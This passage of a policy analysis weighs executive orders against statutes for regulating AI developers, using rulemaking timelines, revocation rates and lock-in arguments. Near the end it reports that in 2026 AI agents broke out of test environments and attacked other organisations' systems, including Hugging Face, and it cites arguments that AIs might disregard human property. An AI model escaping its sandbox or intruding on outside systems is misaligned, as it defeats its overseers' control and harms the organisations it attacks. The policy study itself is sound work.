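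Other counts give very different figures. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, in which rules with large economic effects took about 2.5 years on average, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* puts the average at 4.4 years for such rules when the agency first asked for comments on whether to regulate. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days, with 46.3% of rules taking less than a year.

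These figures conflict less than they appear to, because Cato counts from an agency's first published notice, while GAO counts from when the agency begins work, and drafting can take years. The few rules that take a decade also raise an average much more than a median. An estimate of 401 days looks optimistic for a new rule on AI developers, which would be complex and contested and which companies might fight at every stage.

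Agencies can move faster by not publishing a draft for public comment if they find good cause to skip that step, as GAO noted in a 2026 review. The same finding lets them skip the 60 days that major rules must normally wait before taking effect. But opponents can challenge the finding in court.

### Can legislatures act quickly?

People often claim that law can't keep up with AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* contrasts regulatory processes that take years with technologies that change in months, and predicts that the AI Act will be hard to amend.

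The EU then amended it in about eight months. The Commission submitted its proposal on November 19, 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the new law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers had a deadline because the existing high-risk rules would start on August 2 unless they acted. They were also mainly postponing duties, which takes less preparation than creating them. But the law also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that this ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. So a new EU prohibition can be proposed and take effect in little more than a year if it is narrow and faces little opposition.

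The US Congress has moved much faster after a shock. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Few legislators wanted to be blamed for delay, and the Justice Department had much of the text ready because it had sought some of the same powers in the 1990s. House leaders also replaced the Judiciary Committee's unanimously approved compromise with a different text, which members had little time to read. Sunset clauses on several of the surveillance powers reassured some doubters. The law could start working at once because it mostly gave new powers to agencies that already had staff to use them.

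The haste left lasting flaws in the law. The Act made it easier for the FBI to issue national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, and in 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused them. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not authorise the government's mass collection of telephone records, which had run for years on a disputed reading of one section.

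Loose drafting can be useful in an emergency. In 2008, Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. The Treasury had planned to buy troubled mortgage assets, but the wording was broad enough that it could buy shares in banks instead, which it did before the end of October. An AI law written in a crisis might need the same flexibility, though that would also give a great deal of discretion to whoever was in office.

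Congress can act quickly without a crisis when its procedure allows it. A special process lets both houses cancel recent agency rules by simple majority, with strict limits on debate in the Senate. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Rules Took Years to Craft…* found that 15 repeals made this way took an average of 48 days from beginning to end. That speed is less encouraging for anyone hoping to create a new regime, since a repeal needs only a sentence of text.

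These are also cases that people remember because Congress acted. A fair estimate would include the shocks after which Congress did nothing, and the AI incidents of 2026 may turn out to be among them. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that two months after the Hugging Face attack, no federal law required AI companies to report such incidents. Although a campaign can't count on a crisis, it can have a careful draft ready for one, which would shorten the lag and avoid some of the mistakes of 2001.

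### Which rules would be operating in mid-2028?

If the critical period begins in mid-2028, the EU's duties on general-purpose models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act should all be in effect, unless someone repeals or suspends them. The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have been in effect for about seven months, unless lawmakers postpone them again. Its rules for systems inside products would take effect a month after the period begins, but this matters little for the automation of AI research, because they govern uses such as medical devices, not the development of frontier models. Illinois's audit duty would have begun, though some companies might not have completed an audit.

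If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the list shrinks to the EU's general-purpose duties, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. None of the audits under the three state laws would have started.

The cases above give a rough idea of when a rule that nobody has yet proposed would take effect. The figures below assume that work on it begins in December 2026 and moves at the same pace as in the earlier case.

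| Pace | Rule would apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Biden order's first reports | March 2027 |
| EU amendment of 2026, to entry into force | August 2027 |
| SB 53, from introduction | December 2027 |
| Median agency rule in Cato's count, plus 60 days | March 2028 |
| RAISE Act | October 2028 |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | November 2028 |
| Agency rule taking 2.5 years | June 2029 |
| Average agency rule in GAO's sample | December 2030 |
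| EU general-purpose duties, from the 2021 proposal | March 2031 |

The agency rule in the fourth row meets the mid-2028 deadline only if the agency can publish its draft immediately. A federal statute that relied on a new agency rule would also need time to pass Congress, so without a crisis it would very probably miss the deadline.

A simple state law could take effect in time. If the statute in the worked example moved as fast as SB 53 did from introduction, it would start after one year instead of three, and the break-even multiple with short weights would fall from 3.8 to about 1.8. If it moved at the RAISE Act's pace, it would start in October 2028, a few months too late, and the multiple would hardly change. Waiting ten months for a signature and a compliance date would cut the statute's value by about half.

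## How long do executive actions and laws last?

The worked example assumed that an executive order had a 50% chance of surviving each inauguration and that a statute faced a 3% risk of repeal each year. Judging by the records of past orders and laws, 50% is much too low for a typical order, but too high for a contested one if the next president comes from the other party and behaves as Trump did in 2025. The 3% figure looks reasonable for statutes if it covers serious weakening as well as repeal.

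### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis to study how long executive orders from 1937 to 2013 lasted. This method estimates how likely an order is to end at each point, given that it has lasted so far. It can include the many orders still in force when the data ended, which an average of completed lifetimes would leave out. Thrower found that an order's lifespan depends on both the order itself and the political climate it later faces. Orders that presidents made while in conflict with Congress lasted longer. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to their higher quality and wider support.

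Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected errors in these data and extended them to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party had held both the White House and Congress when the president signed the order.

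Lowande and Poznansky looked only one term ahead because the survival models proved unstable. By adding or dropping control variables, they could make most of the effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. For AI, this means a successor's party matters less than their view of the particular order. A Democratic president might not want to cancel a Republican's order requiring safety tests.

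An order that no president has revoked may still have changed. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31% and amended 21%, although fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote an order. But some revocations changed nothing. In 1986, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, all of which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. These account for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data.

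The larger problem with these averages is that they include many routine orders, such as those that revise the manual for courts-martial, delegate a reporting duty to a cabinet secretary or set up an advisory commission. A new president has little reason to spend time on these. There is more reason to revisit an order that makes AI companies do something expensive, so 11% is probably too low for that kind of order.

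It may also be out of date. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) describes a count of the orders that new presidents reversed in their first 30 days. Nine presidents reversed three or fewer, and Obama reversed the most, with eight. In January and February 2025, Trump revoked 91 of Biden's orders, 67 of them with a single order, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*.

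Earlier presidents also issued different numbers of orders, so shares are more informative than counts. Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year* (2025) lists the totals.

| New president | Predecessor's orders revoked | Predecessor's total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump, first year from 2017 | 11 | 276 | 4% |
| Biden, first 100 days in 2021 | 42 | 220 | 19% |
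| Trump, first year from 2025 | 104 | 162 | 64% |

The first count comes from *Between Two Fires*, the second from Lawfare and the third from The Washington Times (2026). They cover slightly different periods, but that can't explain a rise from 4% to 64%. Trump's particular hostility to Biden might explain it, but his general style can't, since he is responsible for both the lowest share and the highest. If hostility to Biden is the reason, the next president could return to something like Biden's 19%. But Trump also showed how easily a president can revoke orders in bulk, and a successor from the other party would inherit a long list of his orders to cancel.

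An executive order's age gives it limited protection from being revoked. In 2025, Trump also revoked Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors, which had survived for almost sixty years under presidents of both parties. In an earlier variation of the worked example, an order was safe once it had survived one inauguration. That now looks too optimistic for an order on a subject that people still fight about.

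### Federal programs and major laws

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked 2,059 federal programs that existed between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a program had about a 1% chance of ending outright and a 4–5% chance of ending or changing substantially, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programs that lasted a decade became steadily safer, partly because interest groups and government offices had formed around them.

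Congress also cut or ended more programs after the majority changed, with a spike in the first year of Reagan's presidency. When the party that had been in the majority lost 10% of its seats, spending on programs fell by around 4%.

These rates probably understate the risk to a law on AI developers. A federal program usually spends public money on people who notice if it stops. A law requiring safety tests would impose costs on a few rich companies and spread its benefits across the public, so its supporters would be less attentive and its opponents would be determined. A 4–5% yearly risk of serious change is therefore a better starting point than 1%, even though some changes would strengthen the law.

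LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* also reports Ragusa's finding about united parties returning to power, drawing on his study with Nate Birkhead of major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. Their model implies that when Republicans regained both houses in 1995 after a long time in the minority, a typical increase in party unity raised the chance of repeal by 208%. If a party had already controlled both houses for a decade, extra unity made no difference. A constant rate of 3% a year hides this pattern, so for a campaigner who wants a law to last until a particular date, it helps to check which elections come before then.

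Ragusa and Birkhead also found that Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. This is weak evidence that an AI law passed during an emergency may be at risk of early repeal. If voters come to think the emergency has ended, the law's opponents will have a new argument for repealing it.

### Policies that barely passed

A law may last a long time simply because most people want it, in which case they might have got it anyway. Economist Zach Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design to separate the effect of passing a policy from the effect of its popularity. He collected more than 800 state policies put to a referendum since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Whether such a measure gets 49.9% or 50.1% is largely luck, so the narrow winners and losers should have been about equally popular, and later differences between them should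 reflect the result of the vote.

Passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed measures that eventually passed did so in the first few years or decades.

The figure for the policies that lost is an estimate of the good that other measures would have done anyway, which the formula needs. In the long run, those policies were in force about half as often as the ones that won. It is therefore plausible that other rules would supply half of the benefit by 2041, as in the earlier variation on the worked example, though this may be too pessimistic for a date only fifteen years away.

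Freitas-Groff also estimated the effect of running a successful campaign compared with not running one. This effect was larger, at around 60 points, because a policy that loses a vote still has supporters who can try again, while one that nobody proposes may have none. The estimate assumes that winning has the same effect on a first attempt as on later ones. If the estimate is right, starting a campaign on a neglected AI rule is worth more than helping an existing campaign win.

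His smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern, except that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Similarly, California enacted SB 53, a weaker bill, after the veto of SB 1047.

Freitas-Groff thinks policies that pass narrowly last so long because they stop getting attention. He found no sign that voters changed their minds after a policy passed or that policies built up their own support. Persistence was similar across topics, political orientations and budget sizes. It was lower for policies that affected many people directly or had been in the news a lot before the vote, though he describes the difference as modest.

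That finding suggests that AI rules may be less durable than the policies in his sample, most of which drew little attention for decades. A rule on AI developers would get the most attention in the critical period, and the repeal rate could be high in those months even if the average rate is low. The referendum evidence is a strong guide to how long a policy lasts when left alone, but a weak one to whether it would survive pressure.

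### What happened to two AI rules

Trump revoked Biden's AI order and 66 other orders in a single document. Three days later, he signed another order that told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to undo anything that conflicted with the new policy. The government stopped requiring companies to report their safety tests about a year after the requirement began.

Some other parts of the policy lasted. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on how federal agencies should use AI, but it kept the agencies' chief AI officers and extra checks for "high-impact" uses. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up shortly after the order. Under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it continued to test companies' models under voluntary agreements.

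The binding duty on companies to report under Biden's order ended at once, while several duties on officials survived in an altered form. For a campaigner who mainly wanted mandatory reports, the order ended completely. The provisions' different fates are what one would expect if revocation depends on who objects, since AI companies had little reason to lobby against chief AI officers. This is only one case, but it suggests that campaigners should estimate each provision's chance of survival separately.

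The "diffusion rule" was even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department published it on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips according to the buyer's country. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely, most other countries faced limits, and existing bans on exports to countries such as China continued. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run a copy needs them.

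Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips, publicly opposed it. On May 13, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Ending enforcement was enough to free the companies before any formal repeal.

The rule's main duties were due to begin four months after publication, a short lag for an agency rule. But the presidency changed hands in that time, and the duties never took effect. If the department had published the rule a year earlier, they would have been in effect for about eight months before the inauguration. Policy can also change in the middle of a president's term, as Trump's reversals on chip sales to China since December 2025 show.

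### Survival over two, five and ten years

The following table converts these rates into the chance that a rule is still operating after two, five and ten years, assuming it starts at the beginning of January 2027. The two-year mark falls a few weeks before the January 2029 inauguration. One new presidential term has begun by the five-year mark, and two have begun by the ten-year mark.

| Rule | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
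| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical order: 11% revoked in each new term | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| Contested order: 50% chance of a hostile president each term | 100% | 68% | 46% |
| Contested order: one hostile president from 2029 to 2037 | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| Federal program: 1% end each year | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Federal program: 4.5% end or change each year | 91% | 79% | 63% |
| Order in the worked example | 100% | 50% | 25% |
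| Statute in the worked example | 94% | 86% | 74% |

For the contested orders, I assume that a hostile president revokes 64%, as Trump did in his first year, and that a friendly one revokes none. All the figures for orders leave out the chance that the president who signed an order will cancel it, so the 100% figures are slightly too high.

Executive orders and statutes are about equally likely to survive their first two years. Orders appear slightly safer, but only on the assumption that presidents keep their own orders, and a small risk that they reverse them would erase that lead. If AI arrives before January 2029, a statute's reputation for durability is therefore almost no reason to prefer it. The two differ more in how likely each is to be won and how long each takes to start.

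This conclusion depends on when in a presidential term the order starts. An order that started in January 2028 would reach its second anniversary under a new president. Its chance of surviving those two years would be 89% if it was typical, 68% if it was contested, and 36% if it was contested and the new president was hostile. The statute's figures would not change.

The typical order's ten-year survival rate of 79% is also surprisingly high, and it falls between the two figures for federal programs. The average order is therefore about as durable as the average program, and a large gap appears only when the order is contested. But a contested statute would also do worse than the average program, and none of these studies gives a good estimate of how much worse. The table therefore lacks the fairest comparison, which is between an order and a statute that the same people want to remove.

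The new rates change the break-even multiple much more on long timelines than on short ones. In the figures below, everything else in the worked example stays the same.

| Chance of losing the order at each inauguration | Multiple, short weights | Multiple, long weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11%, typical order | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 32%, contested order, hostile president half the time | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 50%, worked example | 3.8 | 1.0 |
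| 64%, contested order, hostile president every time | 3.5 | 0.7 |

With short weights, the multiple stays between 3.5 and 5.1 because half of the probability is on mid-2028, before the next inauguration. Someone with short timelines can therefore use almost any of these rates and reach a similar answer. With long weights, the order may be worth anywhere from about three-quarters as much as an equally effective statute to more than twice as much. People who expect AI to arrive late therefore need to estimate how hostile future presidents will be to the particular order they are considering.

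### Does the legal form make statutes last?

All of these comparisons could mislead if campaigns that win statutes differ from campaigns that win orders. This is Foster's selection argument, which the worked example touched on when it allowed for weak campaigns. Suppose that strong campaigns win statutes, 90% of which last ten years, while weak campaigns settle for orders, 40% of which last that long. Statutes would appear more than twice as durable as orders, but a weak campaign that won a statute might still have only a 40% chance of keeping it for ten years.

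Foster's model shows how this could happen. Policy is a position on a line, starting at zero, and a left-leaning group wants to move it to the left. The group and its right-leaning opponents both spend resources to influence politicians. Congress's preferred position becomes

c + k_R − k_L

where c is the position it started with, k_R is what the right-leaning group spends and k_L is what the left-leaning group spends. A sympathetic president can act without Congress, but can move policy no further than a distance d from zero. If the left-leaning group is strong enough to pull Congress beyond that limit, it gets a statute. If it isn't, the president acts alone.

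In the model's second stage, opponents hold both the presidency and Congress, so they can legally undo either an executive action or a law. A group loses its policy only if it started weak and stayed weak, because any other group can apply enough pressure to defend it.

In 2025, Trump revoked most of Biden's orders, while two of Biden's largest laws, on infrastructure and semiconductor manufacturing, remained intact, The Washington Times reports. The laws may have survived because of their political support rather than their legal form. Both passed with votes from both parties and sent money to states that voted for Trump, and Foster says this kind of support would protect a policy in any form.

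A third Biden law, the Inflation Reduction Act, had weaker support. It contained large tax credits for clean energy, and Congress passed it in 2022 with no Republican votes. In July 2025, a Republican Congress cut back many of those credits even though they were written into statute, which fits Foster's argument well.

Yet the legal form affected how long Biden's policies lasted. Trump could cancel the executive orders on his first day, whereas cutting the tax credits took almost six months and needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. Republicans used a special process that lets budget bills pass the Senate without the 60 votes most bills need. Congress generally can't use that process to repeal duties that have little effect on the budget, such as a requirement to test AI models. Opponents of such a requirement would need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it, or would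 have to weaken it in other ways, for example by cutting the regulator's funding.

The referendums Freitas-Groff studied also count against the strongest version of the selection argument. Policies that narrowly passed had similar support on the day of the vote to those that narrowly failed, but were far more likely to be in force decades later. Differences in campaign strength can't explain that gap, so being the law itself gave a policy a large advantage. His results also fit poorly with the idea that policies survive by creating their own supporters, though Foster's cannabis case and the fact that federal programs become safer as they age suggest that this sometimes happens.

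None of this evidence directly tests whether a weak campaign would do better with a statute than with an order. A statute probably does protect a rule better, but by less than a simple comparison of orders and statutes would suggest.

If a campaign has few allies, its statute might face a yearly repeal risk of 10% instead of 3%. In the worked example, that raises the break-even multiple from 3.8 to 5.3 with short weights and from 1.0 to 1.7 with long ones. Such a campaign gains less from a statute than the average campaign does, unless it can also recruit people who would defend the law after it passes.

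## Do only the rules in force at the critical period count?

The worked example gave a rule credit only if it was in force when AI arrived, and there is a good argument for scoring rules that way. Supporters of rules on AI developers mainly want to prevent disasters that current systems are too weak to cause, so a rule that ends before systems become dangerous has prevented little. By the end of the critical period, the most important outcomes are settled, so a rule that lasts longer can't change them. An order that a president revokes a week after the critical period is therefore worth as much as a statute that lasts until 2060, provided both were in force throughout the period.

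The view that only the rules in force at the critical period count is roughly right for a duty to test models before release. It is wrong for policies that build something up beforehand, because their effects can continue after repeal. It may also be wrong for rules about who controls AI afterwards.

### Rules that protect only while they operate

A duty to test AI models before release protects people only from models that companies release while the duty applies. If a president lifts the duty in March and a company releases a dangerous model in April, two years of earlier tests will not prevent that release. The company might keep testing out of habit or fear of lawsuits, but it could skip any test that delayed a valuable release. The value of a rule like this therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it is to be in force during the critical period.

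A rule in force at the critical period must also suit the technology of that time. Anton Leicht points out in *A Moving Target* that lawmakers keep writing rules for the technology of the day. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models relied on how much computing power was used to train a model, and on checks before release. Companies then began to improve their models by letting them compute for longer while answering, and by releasing frequent updates. The thresholds and checks suited these methods badly, and the EU had to adjust them through its code of practice. Leicht thinks California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had similar problems.

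This weakness counts more against durable rules, because a law that has been in force for ten years is more likely to describe outdated technology. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting an agency update the law's definitions, although a hostile government could use the same power to narrow them.

### Policies that build something up

Some policies have effects that a later government can't easily undo. Lowande and Poznansky, whose revocation rates for executive orders were given earlier, also sorted orders by whether they had such effects. They counted an order if it released assets the government could not recover, such as land or classified information, if it moved or altered property, or if it set aside property or staff for a particular purpose. About 41% of orders qualified. Presidents later revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the rest.

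The difference remained after they controlled for political conditions and features of the orders, such as topic, length and news coverage. They attribute it to a president gaining less from revoking an order whose results will remain anyway. However, they classified orders from the text alone, 63% of them by automated phrase matching, and assumed that officials had carried them out.

One of their cases concerns the surplus military weapons and vehicles that the US Defense Department has passed to local police since 1997. In 2015, after a public controversy, Obama signed an order that recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some camouflage clothing. It also stopped the department from handing out .50-calibre weapons. Within six months, every police agency with the recalled items had removed them from its inventory. The military had no use for them and storage was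 expensive, so the department had most of them destroyed. In Michigan, troops blew up the old vehicles during target practice.

Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this made no practical difference. The department could again offer police the vehicles, but many had been scrapped. The amount of equipment in circulation did not generally rise. The department also gave out no .50-calibre weapons, although it now could. Destruction can't explain this, since Obama's order had only stopped the department from giving out those weapons, so there must also have been another cause. The recall was also small. Still, the order's effects outlasted the roughly two years it was in force.

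The AI equivalents would probably fade faster than a destroyed vehicle:

- **Evaluation staff.** The government's AI testing institute outlasted the Biden order, but staff can leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, and testing methods go out of date.
- **Lab security.** A company that has bought secure computers to comply with a rule will probably keep them after the rule ends. It can quickly drop procedures that slow its researchers down, however, and every new model needs protecting.
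- **Chips not exported.** Lifting an export ban does not instantly deliver the chips that a country would have bought. Suppose a ban keeps out a million chips, and a chip loses half of its value relative to new ones each year. Two years after the ban ends, the missing chips are equivalent to 250,000 new ones. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that a breakthrough in algorithms could make China's small stock of chips as capable as the much larger American one.

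These policies could still be valuable in the critical period even if they have been repealed by then. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists lab security and export controls among the ways the United States could keep or extend its lead. With a large enough lead, the United States could slow AI development at the crucial time without being overtaken.

Effects that outlast a rule's revocation favour the order in the worked example, because the order is more likely than the statute both to be won and to be revoked later. If a revoked rule keeps half of its effect at the end of 2031 and none at the end of 2041, the break-even multiple rises from 3.8 to 4.1 with short weights and from 1.0 to 1.2 with long weights. If half of the effect never faded, the multiples would be 4.3 and 1.9. So a campaign for a policy with lasting effects has less reason to insist on a statute.

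Governments have more reason to start early on policies that build capacity than on rules. A duty to test could be useful in its first week if testers were available, but an order to recruit testers would achieve almost nothing in that time. A president also needs resources to build capacity. Lowande and Poznansky found that the share of orders with hard-to-reverse results fell from a majority before the early 1950s to about one in five since Reagan. They found none in education or social welfare, where presidents have had almost no property to move around. In AI policy, a president has some assets, such as government staff and computers, but private companies own the leading models.

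Effects that outlast a policy can also be bad. Obama failed to close Guantánamo Bay partly because officials under George W. Bush had gathered little evidence that a court could use, and coercive interrogation had left some of what they had open to legal challenge. The effects of an order encouraging companies to publish a dangerous model's weights would be even harder to undo, since nobody could recall the copies.

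### Rules for what comes afterwards

Other rules, such as a rule that military AI must refuse to help with a coup, would matter mainly after the critical period. The rules in force during that period may help to settle the outcome. The argument that only those rules count leaves out the later years because it depends on the outcome already being settled.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the main argument for this in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They call a feature of society *locked in* at a certain time if people were notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

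Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises how AGI could keep a set of rules in force. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then build its police and military AI to obey that constitution, and keep copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. It could also reload the original version from time to time to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Human institutions change partly because the people running them die and their successors want something different. An AGI wouldn't die, so it could enforce the constitution indefinitely. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would comply.

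*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise concludes that regimes could entrench themselves during a period of enormous change, and that a world government's constitution could last an extremely long time.

On this view, rules that exist when AGI arrives have an advantage, because whoever writes its instructions will probably start from existing law. Small details could then have large effects. Forethought notes that the Outer Space Treaty repeatedly mentions "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which emphasizes the Moon although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources. It suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system, a clause that might meet little opposition today.

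A statute is probably more likely than an executive order to shape the AGI's instructions. A president who didn't want an order to influence them could revoke it the day before they were set, whereas repealing a statute would take an act of Congress, at least if the president still respected Congress's authority.

One objection is that the arrival of AGI could sweep existing law away. Whether it would depends partly on how AI systems would treat human rules, and there is sharp disagreement about this in the case of property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that if there were many AIs and none could win a revolution alone, even an AI with no concern for people might respect existing property rights, because revolution would be risky. Guive accepts that this works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different arrangement. *Won't AIs need the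 rule of law?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that they would switch, since AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring ours, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

People sometimes object more generally that no society has ever stayed the same for long. Forethought answers that some of the main causes of past change, including the deaths of rulers and the arrival of new technology, may end. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that lock-in is possible. Forethought also thinks that the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any particular regime. A state law on incident reports is therefore unlikely to be locked in. The possibility of lock-in makes durable rules on who commands the most powerful AI and what it must refuse to do more valuable, but adds very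 little to the value of a testing duty.

Lock-in is also a reason to be wary of durable policies. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, because we don't yet know enough to settle questions such as AI rights permanently. A law could expire after 20 years, or after AI systems had done a set amount of computation. The computation limit would bring the review forward if decades of progress happened in a few years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

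### How long does the critical period last?

If the critical period lasts six months, the same president will probably be in office throughout, and Congress will have little time to pass a new law. If it lasts six years, it will include at least one inauguration and three congressional elections. Whether a rule survives those elections would then matter a great deal, even to someone who expects the period to begin next year.

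If AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects a fast transition driven mostly by software. Few governments would have adopted AI widely, and there would be no binding international agreement on the most powerful systems. People would also have little time to use human-level AI on the problem before *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than any person) arrived.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the period between AGI and superintelligence to last "years at least". He argues that the economy will be slow to adopt AGI, further progress may need technical breakthroughs, and companies will need time to build more computing capacity. He expects governments in this period to be open to drastic measures, including disastrous ones, because AI may by then have destroyed many jobs and increased the risk of war. He says his argument does not apply for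 people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion.

There is little direct evidence for either view. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been faster since October 2025, which suggests that the acceleration can build over a year or more. But that evidence comes from the period before AI can do the research by itself. Leicht's point about slow adoption is also weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately.

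The worked example depends heavily on the length of the period. With short weights, lengthening it from two years to four lowers the break-even multiple from about 2 to about 1.3. A four-year period that began in mid-2028 would end in mid-2032, and the statute would be ready for more than half of it.

Leicht thinks that too little is known about superintelligence to write useful rules for it yet, and that most attempts have missed the point. He would rather help governments make good decisions when the time comes, by limiting the damage to jobs, sharing access to AI more evenly between countries and making officials better informed. Many of these policies can have effects that outlast their legal basis. Leicht's timetable therefore increases the value of lasting policies, but he would put more effort into expertise than into rules on developers.

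### Who would want to lift the rule?

Even a short critical period gives a president time to revoke an order. The president may also be most eager to do so then, because a delay of a few weeks could make a company or country lose its lead. Forethought describes this problem for an agreement to slow down between the United States and China. If progress is fast enough, each side will be tempted to break the agreement and get ahead before the other finds out.

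The pressure could be weaker than this suggests. Forethought also thinks that the leaders of both countries would want to slow a very rapid transition, because it could threaten their own hold on power, and that each would probably find out if the other cheated. Danger can also increase support for rules. In August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security.

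This is evidence that an incident can win a rule new supporters. But a company gives up little by asking for a rule after an embarrassing accident. It would give up much more by obeying a rule that was about to make it lose its lead, and nobody yet knows how companies would behave in that position.

To include this pressure in the worked example, suppose that an order still in force when the critical period begins has a 40% chance of being suspended and a statute has a 10% chance, both invented figures. With short weights, the order's score falls from 0.40 to 0.24 and the statute's from 0.105 to 0.095, so the break-even multiple falls from 3.8 to 2.5. With long weights, the statute now leads by 0.16 to 0.10 instead of tying with the order, and the multiple is 0.7.

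The effect is larger if the critical period is also longer. The figures below use short weights and assume that a suspension lasts for the whole period.

| Length of critical period | Multiple without suspensions | Multiple with suspensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Two years | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Four years | 1.3 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the statute is slightly better than an equally effective order, even for someone who gives a 50% chance to mid-2028. This depends on every month of the period being equally important. If the decisive events all came in the first few months, the first row would be a better guide.

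A statute's resistance to pressure doesn't matter until the statute takes effect. If the critical period were certain to begin in mid-2028 and end within a few months, the order would be better even with a 90% chance of suspension, because the statute would score zero. A statute with a one-year lag would start in time, and with short weights its multiple would fall from 1.8 to 1.2. People with short timelines therefore have good reason to want a statute that is hard to lift, but only if they can get it quickly.

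The comparison also depends on the gap between the order's 40% chance of suspension and the statute's 10%. With short weights and a one-day critical period, the order's chance would have to be about 76% for the two rules to be equal. If Congress were as likely to suspend the statute as a president would be to suspend the order, the multiple would return to 3.8.

For some statutes, 10% is probably too low. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53's reporting and publication duties. An attorney general who decided not to sue could in effect suspend those duties without a vote. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That is less than 0.2%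 of a year's revenue for any of them, so a company in a race might simply pay it. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million.

A campaigner who wants a rule to survive pressure should check who has to act before the rule binds anyone. Allowing several authorities to enforce a statute would make it harder to suspend, though companies would probably fight harder to stop it from passing.

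### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models, both binding on frontier developers, were already in force.

SB 53 did not lead to a mandatory report of the attack on Hugging Face. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the office that receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Brandon Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, on the San Francisco news site Mission Local).

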